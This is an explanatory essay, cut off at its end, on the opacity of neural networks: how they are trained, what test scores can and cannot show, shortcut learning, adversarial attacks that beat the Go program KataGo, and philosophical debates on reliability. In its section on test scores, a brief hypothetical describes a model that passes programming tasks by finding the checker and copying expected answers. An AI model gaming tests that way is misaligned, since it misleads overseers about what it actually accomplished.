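# The opacity of neural networks: measuring how well they perform and explaining how they do it

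## What a trained network is, and two questions to ask about it

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns input numbers into output numbers through a long series of multiplications and additions. Engineers choose its overall shape, but an automatic procedure called training gradually adjusts the numbers it multiplies by until the outputs are close to the desired ones. Such networks label photographs, play board games and generate the replies of conversational assistants. Their builders can measure how often they succeed to within a fraction of a percent, but often cannot say what procedure inside the network produces that success. We can know how well a network performs without knowing how it works, even when it is small enough to write out in three lines of algebra.

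### Neurons, weights and layers

The basic unit of a neural network is the neuron. The name comes from a simplified 1943 model of the nerve cell, but a neuron in a modern network is only a piece of arithmetic. Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define it as a unit that multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds the products and another number called the bias, and passes the total through a simple non-linear function. Weights and biases are both parameters, the numbers that training sets. From here on, "weight" refers to both.

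A neuron with three inputs might have multipliers of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 and a bias of 0.5. If the inputs are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, the total is 0.87. The most common non-linear function, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, leaves a positive total unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero, so this neuron outputs 0.87. With a bias of −0.5, the total would be −0.13 and the neuron would output 0. This output is called the neuron's activation. After training, the weights stay the same for every input, while the activations change with the input.

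Neurons are arranged in layers. Each layer takes the activations of the previous one as input, and the layers between the network's input and output are called hidden. The non-linear function makes multiple layers useful, because a stack of purely linear layers can do no more than a single linear layer, just as multiplying by 3 and then by 2 is the same as multiplying by 6.

Exclusive-or is a standard small example of a task that needs a hidden layer. Given two inputs that are each 0 or 1, the network must output 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. A single neuron with an on/off output cannot do this. Suppose it outputs 1 when w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b is above zero, and 0 otherwise. It gives 0 on (0,0) only if b is zero or less. It gives 1 on both (1,0) and (0,1) only if w1 + b and w2 + b are both above zero, which makes their sum, w1 + w2 + 2b, above zero. Since b is not positive, w1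 + w2 + b is at least as large as that sum, so the neuron wrongly outputs 1 on (1,1). Minsky and Papert proved this in 1969.

With one hidden layer of two neurons the task becomes easy. Call this Network A:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
output = h1 − 2·h2

Jurafsky and Martin give this solution, following an earlier textbook. Their version also applies a ReLU to the output, which doesn't change the result for any input used below. The network's procedure is easy to describe. The value of h1 equals the number of inputs that are on, and h2 is 1 if both are on and 0 otherwise. The output is h1 minus twice h2, so when both inputs are on, it is 2 − 2 = 0.

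### How training sets the weights

Network A has nine weights, counting multipliers of 1 and biases of 0, and a person chose all nine. In practice, people almost never choose a network's weights by hand. Training starts with a set of examples whose correct outputs are known and a loss, a single number that is large when the network's outputs are far from the correct ones and small when they are close. Gradient descent then lowers the loss. For each weight, the computer calculates the slope, which is how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight alone moved slightly. It then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process.

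A single weight of Network A is enough to show how training works. Suppose the multiplier on h2 starts at −1 and the other eight weights are already in place and fixed. Let the loss be the sum, over the four possible inputs, of the squared difference between the output and the correct answer. Three of the inputs leave h2 at 0, so the network already gets them right. On (1,1) it outputs 2 − 1 = 1 where it should output 0, so the loss is 1. The slope for this weight is twice the error times h2, which is 2. With a step size of 0.1, the weight moves from −1 to −1.2, the output on (1,1) falls to 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.64. The next update brings the weight to −1.36. Every update removes a fifth of the remaining error, and after twenty updates the weight is about −1.99. The updates have brought it close to −2, the value at which the two terms cancel on (1,1), without anyone writing a rule for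 that case.

A real training run adjusts all the weights at once, starting from small random numbers. An algorithm called backpropagation computes the slopes by working backwards from the loss through the layers, using the chain rule of calculus. People still choose many things, including the number of layers and neurons, the non-linear function, the step size, the loss and the examples, but they don't choose the value of any particular weight.

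### Two networks with the same score

Now take a different network, Network B, which also has two hidden neurons:

g1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
g2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
output = g1 + g2

In Network B, at most one of the two hidden neurons is above zero at a time, and the output is the size of the difference between the inputs. When each input is 0 or 1, the output is 1 if exactly one input is 1 and 0 otherwise, so Network B also solves exclusive-or. The table gives every number inside both networks for the task's four inputs, followed by two inputs outside the task.

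| Input (x1, x2) | A: h1, h2 | A: output | B: g1, g2 | B: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| (2, 0) | 2, 1 | 0 | 2, 0 | 2 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Both networks score 4 out of 4, but their hidden activations differ. In Network A, the inputs (0,1) and (1,0) produce identical hidden activations, so you can't tell from them which input was on. In Network B you can, but (0,0) and (1,1) produce identical hidden activations.

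These differences explain the last two rows. Network A's output depends only on the total of its inputs, and (2,0) has the same total as (1,1), so the network outputs 0 for both. Network B outputs the gap between its inputs, which is 2. Neither output is wrong, because exclusive-or is not defined for an input of 2. But if a 2 came up in use, the two networks would behave differently despite having the same perfect record.

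We can ask how well either network performs and by what steps it turns inputs into outputs. A performance measurement answers the first question by estimating how often, or by how much, the network succeeds on inputs from a stated source. A mechanistic explanation answers the second by accurately describing the steps that happen inside the network. For exclusive-or, the performance measurement has no sampling error because the test covers all four possible inputs. But it doesn't show whether the network counts its inputs or compares them.

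The input (2,0) is itself a test, and it does tell the two networks apart. But a tester needs some reason to try it, and plausible-looking checks can miss the difference. If one input stays at 0 or 1 while the other varies smoothly between 0 and 1, Networks A and B always agree. Within this range, they differ only when both inputs are strictly between 0 and 1, as at (0.5, 0.5). Even testing every pair of inputs that are zero or above would not always reveal a network's steps. A network with three hidden neurons, computing 2·ReLU(x1 − x2) − ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2), gives the same output as Network B for all those pairs but uses different steps.

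Training on the four examples cannot distinguish Network A from Network B either. The loss depends only on the outputs, and it is zero for both networks. The gradient is also zero there, so gradient descent stays at either network once it arrives. Where it ends up depends on the starting weights.

### When nobody chose the weights

The person who chose the −2 in Network A can say what it is for. Their explanation is not proof, but it supplies a hypothesis that a few lines of arithmetic can check. A trained network comes with no such hypothesis. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined the consequences of this in a network barely larger than the ones above, with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They trained it until it computed exclusive-or perfectly, then used exhaustive search to try to find out how it did so.

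They searched in two directions. First, they started from the network and looked for procedures. They took every possible sub-network, called a circuit, deleted everything outside it, and checked whether it still solved the task. Eighty-five circuits did. For each of these, they looked for ways to label its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that fitted the activations, and found 535.8 labellings per circuit on average. Then they started from two candidate procedures made of logic gates and looked for places in the network where either might be running. They tested these by changing an internal value and checking whether the output changed as it would if the network were running that procedure. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each procedure.

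Networks A and B each have a procedure that is plain from the network's formula. Here, a single network has many rival accounts, even with every weight visible. Méloux and colleagues count two accounts as rivals even when they describe the same procedure but place it in different neurons, so the total is inflated for a reader who cares only about the procedure. Still, both candidate procedures had matches in the network, so the accounts disagree about more than location.

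The problem was worse in a larger network. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of accounts found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced this number, but only up to about four gates. The researchers grant that toy networks may be a poor guide to large language models, but they argue that anyone who expects the problem to vanish at scale has to show why.

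### Billions of weights

Large language models are neural networks that predict the next piece of a text. Most use a design called the transformer, which *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each token a list of numbers (512 in the original design). Jurafsky and Martin's 2025 draft of *Speech and Language Processing* describes this list, called the residual stream, as a running sum. Each component takes its input from the list and adds its result back in. Some of the components are attention heads, which carry information between positions in the text. At the word "it" in "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", a head might draw mostly on the lists for "chicken" and "road". (These proportions are often called attention weights,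 but they are activations, computed afresh for each text.) The other main components are feed-forward layers, which work on each token separately and contain neurons like h1 and h2. A model stacks 12 to 96 or more blocks of attention and feed-forward layers, and converts the final list into a probability for every possible next token.

Training works as it did for the single weight above. For prediction, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. If a model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 after "So long and thanks for", and "all" is the next word, the loss is 0.82. If it had given 0.88, the loss would have been 0.13. The text supplies the correct answer, so no one has to tell the model what the phrase means or where it comes from. According to Jurafsky and Martin's 2026 draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, Meta's Llama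 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and trained on over 15 trillion tokens, and other models range from under a billion parameters to many trillions.

Measuring performance works much the same way at this size as it does for nine weights. Someone runs the network on inputs and compares its outputs with the right answers; the difference is mostly that this takes more computing time. Explaining the network's steps is harder. A computer can print all 405 billion weights and every activation for any given sentence, but the printout doesn't explain what each neuron does. For Network A, we could easily say that one neuron counts the inputs and another cancels the count. Thomas Fel, who studies vision models and spoke to Harvard's Kempner Institute for *A beautiful puzzle*, prefers "glass box" to the usual "black box" for this reason: "We can see it, we just don't know what it means yet." The engineers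 who trained the model can explain why it has as many layers as it does and what text went into its training, but they have no design to consult to find out what a particular weight is for.

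## What a performance measurement tells us, and when it is enough

Suppose a network labels 9,200 of 10,000 test photographs correctly. The score of 92% describes those photographs, but the people who ran the test usually care about photographs the network hasn't seen yet. To estimate how well it will do on those, statisticians treat the test items as a sample from a distribution, meaning a source of inputs together with the probability of each input. The photographs that users will upload next year are such a source. On any given distribution the network has a true success rate, the chance that it handles a randomly drawn input correctly, and the test score estimates that rate. Where items earn marks instead of a pass or a fail, the score estimates the expected mark.

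### How far a score can be from the true rate

A sample can be unrepresentative by chance, but a large one is rarely unrepresentative by much. Wassily Hoeffding put a number on this in 1963. If the tester draws n items independently, s is the score and p is the true rate, then for any margin ε:

P(|s − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²)

If we set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve for the margin, we get ε = √(ln 40 / 2n). For 10,000 items the margin is 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points, so a score of 92% gives a 95% confidence range of 90.6% to 93.4% for the true rate. This means that if many testers each drew their own 10,000 items and calculated a range this way, we would expect at least 95% of the ranges to contain the true rate. With 100 items the margin is 13.6 points. The margin shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, so reducing it to a tenth of a point takes about 1.8 million items.

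A test with no failures supports a sharper conclusion. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ. This chance drops below 5% once f exceeds roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. A system that handles a million requests a day could still fail about 3,000 times a day. Showing with the same confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million trials without a failure.

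Neither calculation uses any fact about the network, so a tester who knows nothing about its steps is at no disadvantage here.

### What the bounds assume

The guarantee holds only if the test items are independent draws from the distribution on which people will use the network. Ten thousand frames from one video, for example, are not independent. The network also has to be finished before anyone tests it on these items, because a network trained on the test items can score well by memorising them.

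Choosing the best of many networks causes a milder version of the same problem. If a team scores 1,000 networks on one test and keeps the winner, the winner probably had some luck. On 10,000 items, the 95% margin is 1.4 points for a single network, but it must widen to 2.3 points to cover all 1,000 at once. The wider margin assumes that the team fixed all 1,000 networks before seeing any scores. If the team adjusts a network after seeing its score and retests it on the same items, the simple formula no longer applies.

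A score is also an average. If one photograph in a hundred was taken at night, a network can fail on all of the night photographs and still score 99%. Someone who hunts for inputs that make the network fail isn't drawing from the distribution, so the bound doesn't apply to what they find. For a few small networks, researchers have instead proved guarantees from the network's mechanism.

A score also depends on what the tester counts. Suppose a model attempts 100 programming tasks. It solves 60 as intended, passes another 20 by finding the checking program and copying the expected answers, and fails the remaining 20. A tester who counts the copied answers as successes reports 80%, one who counts them as failures reports 60%, and one who leaves those tasks out reports 75%. More test items would not settle which figure to use, because the testers disagree about what they are measuring.

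### Right answers from irrelevant cues

A network can score well by relying on something its users would never accept as a reason. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin deliberately built such a classifier for *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016). They trained it to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. Ten of 27 graduate students trusted the classifier after seeing ten of its predictions, eight of which were correct. Only three still trusted it after seeing which parts of each image the predictions depended on.

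*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) named this kind of failure shortcut learning. A shortcut is a rule that works on the usual test items but fails when conditions change. Snow predicts wolves in a collection where the wolves stand in snow, so a classifier that uses snow to identify wolves would score well on a test drawn from the same collection.

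In *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) investigated a medical case of a shortcut that nobody had planned. They trained a network on X-rays pooled from two sources. About 34% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the US National Institutes of Health. They measured performance by AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. AUC equals the chance that the network ranks a randomly chosen patient with the disease above a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The network reached 0.931 on new images from the same two sources, but 0.815 on images from a third hospital system, in Indiana.

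The researchers also found that a network could tell almost perfectly which institution an X-ray came from. In the pooled test, ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without looking for any sign of pneumonia, gives an AUC of 0.861. The pneumonia network could have used the hospital as a cue, and the drop in Indiana is what one would expect if it had. This isn't proof, since image quality and patients also differ between hospitals. The figure of 0.931 was still a correct estimate for the pooled collection, but it would have misled anyone who took it as a measure of how well the network recognises pneumonia.

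### Equal scores, different behaviour

Networks A and B both score perfectly on exclusive-or but disagree on the input (2,0). In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues found the same thing in networks of practical size. They trained a standard image classifier many times on the same photographs, changing only the random seed, which sets, for example, the starting weights and the order of the examples. The copies performed almost identically on the usual test but differed much more on photographs that the researchers had pixelated or otherwise degraded. Networks that grade photographs of the retina also differed more from one another when the photographs came from a type of camera absent from the training set.

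D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many networks that do equally well on held-out data, meaning data from the training distribution that the procedure did not use. Which one it returns depends on incidental details such as the random seed. More held-out data won't distinguish these networks, because they perform about equally well on that distribution. The researchers propose stress tests, which check properties that matter in use, such as whether performance depends on the camera, but a tester has to think of the property first. Because the seed can affect the result, networks trained with different seeds also have to be tested separately, even if they share the same code and data.

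### A superhuman Go program that loses to weak players

Go is a harder test of how far we can rely on a good record. Two players take turns placing stones to surround territory, and a player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling all the empty points next to it. Playing ability is easy to measure because games have winners. A program that trains by playing against itself also faces an opponent that tries to win every game.

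KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked it in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). Its network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A search procedure uses these outputs to explore possible continuations, and the user sets how many positions, or visits, it explores before each move. The researchers estimated that the network was about as good as a top-100 European player without search, and much stronger than any human with 4,096 visits. KataGo's strength therefore depends on both the network and the search.

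The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, to beat KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't read its weights. The adversary began with random weights, played against frozen copies of KataGo, and learned only from its own moves. The researchers started it against weak versions from KataGo's training history and moved on to stronger versions and more search as it improved.

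The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer rules. The researchers added a rule that forbade such passes, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 games. By the rule of three, its true win rate was below 0.3%. But that bound applied only to this adversary. The researchers then trained a new one against the patched KataGo, and it won all 1,048 of its games when KataGo played without search.

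In the new strategy, which doesn't rely on passing, the adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones and then captures the ring. For most of the game, KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and often that estimate collapses only one move before the capture. This cyclic attack won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits. It still won 72% of 50 games against KataGo with 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware. Hoeffding's margin for 50 games is 19 points, so the attack's true win rate might be close to 53%, but KataGo would still lose more games than it won.

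Amateur players beat the adversary, so it did not win by being good at Go. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned its strategy from the game records and, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving the program nine free stones at the start.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%, from positions in which the cyclic attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, and in one set of 50 games it won none. Wang and colleagues then trained it further, and it won 47% of 400 games. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The first was KataGo's own training on cyclic positions, which had gone on for longer by then. The second alternated between training an adversary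 and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer adapted to images. New or retrained adversaries beat all three. The table collects results against KataGo itself. Its figure for the December 2023 network at high search comes from the project's summary page, *Beyond the Board*.

| KataGo version | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
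|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 network | cyclic | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 2022 network | cyclic | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023, trained on cyclic positions | cyclic, retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, more such training | "gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| December 2023 | cyclic, retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | cyclic, retrained | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024, more such training | cyclic, retrained | 65,536 | 56% |
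| After nine rounds of attack and defence | cyclic, last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | cyclic, newly trained adversary | 512 | 81% |

The defences made attacks require more computation and succeed less reliably when KataGo searched more, but they worked much better against adversaries KataGo had already faced than against new ones. In the alternating training, each version of KataGo learned to beat the previous adversary more than 95% of the time with 256 visits. A later adversary still beat the final version in 81% of games, and it needed less than 5% as much computation as KataGo's own training. Humans see the variants of the attack as similar and can stop them about equally easily.

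The transformer result rules out the explanation that convolutional networks in particular are bad at recognizing rings. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, cyclic attacks also work against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai, Golaxy and FineArt. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training is the cause, because a program that plays only against itself may never encounter the positions that expose its mistake.

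KataGo's rating accurately summarised its results against the opponents it had met, and players used the program for years without anyone exploiting its weakness, as far as Wang and colleagues know. But Go has around 10^172 possible positions, and a rating carries almost no information about those that ordinary opponents never produce. It is unclear whether an explanation of the network would have done better. The researchers found the weakness behaviourally, by training an opponent, and examined the network's internals only after KataGo's defeats. They compared two positions that differed by one stone, one with a complete ring and one without. The network's activations diverged sharply at a few places in one layer, which gave them a lead towards an explanation.

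### The argument that reliability is enough

People rely on many things they can't explain, and some philosophers think they can rely on neural networks in the same way. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) defends a position called computational reliabilism. The paper is about computer simulations, which, like networks, can involve more steps than any person could check. Durán later extended the view to machine learning. Applied to networks, the argument is as follows.

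1. A belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones.
2. Whether a process is reliable depends on what it tends to produce, so people can gather evidence of its reliability without following its steps.
3. For some networks, people have gathered enough of this evidence.
4. So people can be justified in believing what those networks output without knowing how the networks arrive at it.

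The first premise comes from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who illustrates it with an espresso machine. If a reliable machine made today's good espresso, the drinker can expect that tomorrow's will probably be good too, without knowing how the machine works. A good espresso that an unreliable machine made by luck is no reason to expect another.

Under Goldman's own theory, the process only has to be reliable, whether or not anyone can show that it is. Durán and Formanek add that a researcher who calls a simulation reliable must have reasons, and that the methods behind those reasons must be reliable too. For example, a simulation that needs random numbers shouldn't be trusted if the program supplying them produces a detectable pattern. They name four sources of evidence: checks that the program correctly solves its equations and matches observations, agreement between differently built models,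 a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge, which they consider weak on its own. They admit they can't say where this chain of reasons stops.

Medicine is the best-known precedent for relying on measured performance without an explanation. Alex John London, in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and that the mechanism of lithium, a standard treatment for bipolar disorder, is still uncertain. Doctors have also harmed patients by trusting plausible but mistaken theories about mechanisms. London concludes that careful evidence that a treatment or diagnostic system works should usually count for more than an explanation of why.

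The comparison is a good one, but the results of a drug trial carry over to new patients because their bodies work in much the same way as those of the patients in the trial. The pneumonia network performed worse at a new hospital, and its developers had no comparable background knowledge about which differences between hospitals would matter.

### How much evidence reliability takes

Durán himself no longer treats accuracy as sufficient. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, discusses a network that two computer scientists, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, trained in 2016 to separate criminals from non-criminals by their faces. They used more than 1,850 identity photographs, about 1,120 of them of people without convictions, and reported an AUC of 0.954. When they assigned the two labels at random and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that the original result wasn't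 simple memorisation. (Durán describes 0.954 as getting about 95% of faces right, but an AUC measures ranking and is not a rate of correct answers.)

Durán denies that this result could justify believing that anyone is a criminal. Crime depends on laws and social circumstances, and no accepted body of knowledge connects it to the distance between a person's eyes. He thinks the evidence for a network's reliability must include its technical performance, its fit with established science, and its acceptance by the relevant communities after testing and debate. A system can also be reliable in one place but not in another. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, was successful in the United States by Durán's account, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched or came close to those of local doctors.

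This makes the position more plausible but more complicated. A test score alone no longer justifies trust, and someone has to judge whether the surrounding evidence is good enough. Durán still thinks that looking inside the face classifier wouldn't help, because justifying an output by citing the functions that produced it would be circular. This seems to dismiss inspection too quickly. Seeing what a network uses may not be enough to justify its output, but it can give people a reason to reject it, as it did for most of the students who had trusted the wolf classifier.

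In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), Kathleen Creel distinguishes between knowing a system's algorithm, knowing its code and knowing what happened on a particular run. She argues that the inputs and outputs of a completely opaque system are not a sufficient basis for explanation, and that transparency helps scientists detect artefacts, which are results that come from the method and not from the thing they are studying. The snow and the hospital are artefacts in this sense. A purely behavioural test can also expose artefacts, but only if someone already suspects them and tests for them, for example by showing the classifier a photograph of a husky in snow.

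In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), Cynthia Rudin questions whether people need opaque models. She discusses COMPAS, a proprietary program that some US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. A list of three rules based on age, sex and number of past offences was about as accurate. Where a model like this exists, users can check both its accuracy and the reasons for its predictions, so the measured reliability of an opaque model does little to justify doing without reasons. Rudin's strongest evidence comes from tables of data in which each column already means something. This evidence is harder to extend to photographs and text, for which nobody has found a three-rule list that performs about as well as a large network.

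Knowing how reliable a network is also doesn't settle what to do when a doctor disagrees with it. Suppose that in a yes-or-no diagnosis the network is right for 90% of patients and the doctor for 85%, and that both are right for 80%. They disagree about 15% of patients, and the network is right about two-thirds of those. Deferring to the network is the better general policy, but the doctor may know that a particular patient is unlike the ones in the test, and the overall rates don't show how much weight that knowledge deserves. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) judges computational reliabilism insufficient, for now, to resolve such disagreements. A later version of the theory, in *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), describes reliability as giving people "defeasible reasons" to use an output, which are reasons that further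 evidence can override. For example, KataGo's record is a good reason to trust its judgement in ordinary games, but a large ring of its own stones on the board is a good reason to stop trusting it.

### When opacity does little harm

*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026), by two philosophers who work alongside astronomers, proposes conditions for trusting an opaque method's score without an explanation of how the method works. The training data should cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities. Researchers should keep track of biases that their choices introduce, and they should test the method in a domain they already know by other means. If they want to use it beyond that domain, its results should agree with those of independent methods.

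A search for asteroids in old Hubble Space Telescope images meets these conditions. Volunteers identified 1,488 asteroid trails by eye, and researchers used these classifications to train an automated system, which they ran on the full archive. It flagged 2,487 possible new trails, and the scientists confirmed 1,701 of them. This check was necessary because nearly a third of the flagged trails failed it. The scientists didn't need to know how the system worked, because they could look at the images themselves.

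Another astronomical network shows how the conditions can fail. Researchers trained it on about a million galaxies from 2,000 simulated universes, and it could estimate the density of matter in a universe to within about 10% from the properties of a single galaxy in it. But there were two families of simulations, which model galaxies differently, and a network trained on either family could not do this for galaxies from the other. Because nobody knew what the networks had learned, it was hard to tell which differences between the families caused the failure. Real galaxies come from neither family, so the 10% figure is little help in predicting how well the method would work on them.

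Mathematics offers the clearest cases of independent checking. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) relies on an old distinction in the philosophy of science between discovery, which is how someone comes up with an idea, and justification, which is why others should accept it. In one of its examples, mathematicians wanted to know whether the geometry of a knot is related to its signature, a whole number that comes from algebra. They trained a network to predict the signature from geometric measurements. It was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, so there was probably a relationship. They calculated how strongly the network's loss responded to each measurement, and used the results to narrow their attention to three. They made a conjecture, found counterexamples to it, corrected it and proved the result. The proof doesn't depend on the network,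 so it would be just as valid if the network had been right by accident.

In Duede's second example, which doesn't end in a proof, a network predicted where the aftershocks of an earthquake would occur with an AUC of 0.85, against 0.583 for the best existing theory. Seismologists then found three known physical quantities, all related to stress in the rock, that accounted for nearly all of the variation in the network's predictions. In Duede's view, the improved theory has to be justified by its own physics and predictions, so the network's opacity doesn't weaken it.

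He objects much more when people treat a network's output as the finding itself. He accepts that success on held-out data gives some support, but says it usually falls short of a scientific discipline's standards. In a footnote to the preprint, he adds that nobody has yet established an account of reliability that goes beyond test accuracy without appealing to the network's internal logic. Durán and Formanek had offered one four years earlier, so the disagreement is over whether their additional sources of evidence are strong enough. They are clearly strong enough for the asteroid search. When a network recommends treatments, nobody can quickly check whether it was right, so the answer depends on the trials behind it and on how closely the new patients resemble the earlier ones.

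### The link between a model and the world

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan moves the debate from trust to understanding. She asks whether scientists can use a network they don't understand to understand something in the world. She argues that they often can, and that the usual obstacle is link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting the patterns the model detects to what is responsible for the phenomenon.

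Sullivan compares three networks that she considers equally opaque. The first detects melanoma in photographs of skin. Doctors already have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer, so the network can help explain why a particular mole needs a biopsy. The second, Deep Patient, predicts diseases from medical records. It shows that such predictions are possible, but there is less evidence about why particular entries go with particular diseases, and some entries may reflect a doctor's decision to order a test rather than the patient's condition. The third predicts sexual orientation from photographs on dating websites. Given five photographs of each person, it could identify the gay person in a pair, one gay and one straight, 91% of the time for men and 83% for women. Its developers took this as support for a theory about hormones before birth, but the network also responded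 to grooming and to how people pose for dating profiles, which have nothing to do with hormones. In Sullivan's view, this network teaches us the least about its subject, and opacity can't be the reason because all three are equally opaque.

The comparison does show that explaining a network wouldn't be enough, since even a complete account of how the dating-site network works would leave the hormone theory without support. But that doesn't make the inside of a network unimportant, because there are two links to establish. Dermatologists can know the first, that the look of a mole is related to cancer, without knowing the second, that a given network bases its answer on the mole. Narla, Kuprel and colleagues (2018), including several of the people who built the melanoma classifier, reported in *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions* that their algorithm was more likely to call a lesion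 malignant if the photograph included a ruler, which dermatologists tend to use on lesions that worry them.

Sullivan requires the modeller to know in broad terms what a network responds to, and she thinks that saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output, can often supply that knowledge. She claims that the modeller does not need to know the finer details. In the case of the skin photographs, a saliency map that highlighted the ruler would have been enough to alert the modeller to the problem, while a high score on more photographs from the same clinics would have hidden it, because those photographs would have had rulers in them too.

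## What it means to call a network opaque

Meta has published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, so in one sense the network is fully transparent. Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, call this kind of transparency "numerically trivial". They still count trained networks as opaque, because a person who has all the numbers may have no idea what rules lead from input to output. Whether that is a real gap in knowledge or only a complaint about length depends on what a person would need to know for the network not to be opaque.

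### Opaque to a person, at a time

The usual definition of opacity comes from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's 2009 work on computer simulations in science, and Greif quotes it in full in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know every epistemically relevant element of it. It is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible for them ever to know all of those elements.

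On this definition, opacity is a relation between a process and a person. A tax calculation can be opaque to the taxpayer and clear to the accountant, and it stops being opaque to the taxpayer once the accountant explains it. Essential opacity is harder to remove. Llama 3.1 405B performs roughly one multiplication per weight for each token it processes, so a person doing one multiplication a second would need about 12,800 years to process a single token. Greif uses "essential" in this practical sense, to mean that the person has no realistic way around the limits on what they can take in, even if following the process is logically possible. Humphreys allowed that some science might be accessible to machines but not to people.

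This kind of opacity isn't unique to networks. According to an essay on the blog Crooked Timber, physicists used Monte Carlo simulations, which work by repeated random sampling, even when they couldn't follow them in practice. The essay also says that human minds are often opaque to each other in the same way.

The difficult word in the definition is "relevant". Greif points out that people want different things from a process, and that there is often no common standard for which elements matter. Someone might mean every individual step. By that standard, adding up 405 billion numbers is essentially opaque too, even though people understand how addition works. Or they might mean the procedure that the steps carry out, which a person can know without following each one. Much of the disagreement about opacity comes from people using "relevant" in these different ways.

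### Secrecy, skill and scale

In 2016 Jenna Burrell, who studies the social effects of technology, distinguished three reasons a system might be opaque. A company or government may keep it secret, or the person looking at it may lack the technical skill to understand it. It may also be opaque even to a specialist with full access, because training adjusts a great many weights to make the outputs accurate, and nothing in that process favours steps a person could follow. Publication and education address the first two problems, but a skilled engineer who has downloaded Llama still faces the third.

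According to Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, Humphreys later named this problem "representational opacity" and attributed it to neural networks because the computer constructs the details of their internal representations. Ratti illustrates this with brain scans. A psychiatrist who prepares data by hand might measure cortical thickness in each scan and give the program that number, which everyone in the field understands. A network that works on the raw image computes its own intermediate quantities, and someone then has to work out what, if anything, each one measures. Ratti thinks Humphreys was too pessimistic about how this affects science, because researchers still control other parts of the work.

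### What transparency would require

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) asks what would make a model transparent and finds three answers in the literature.

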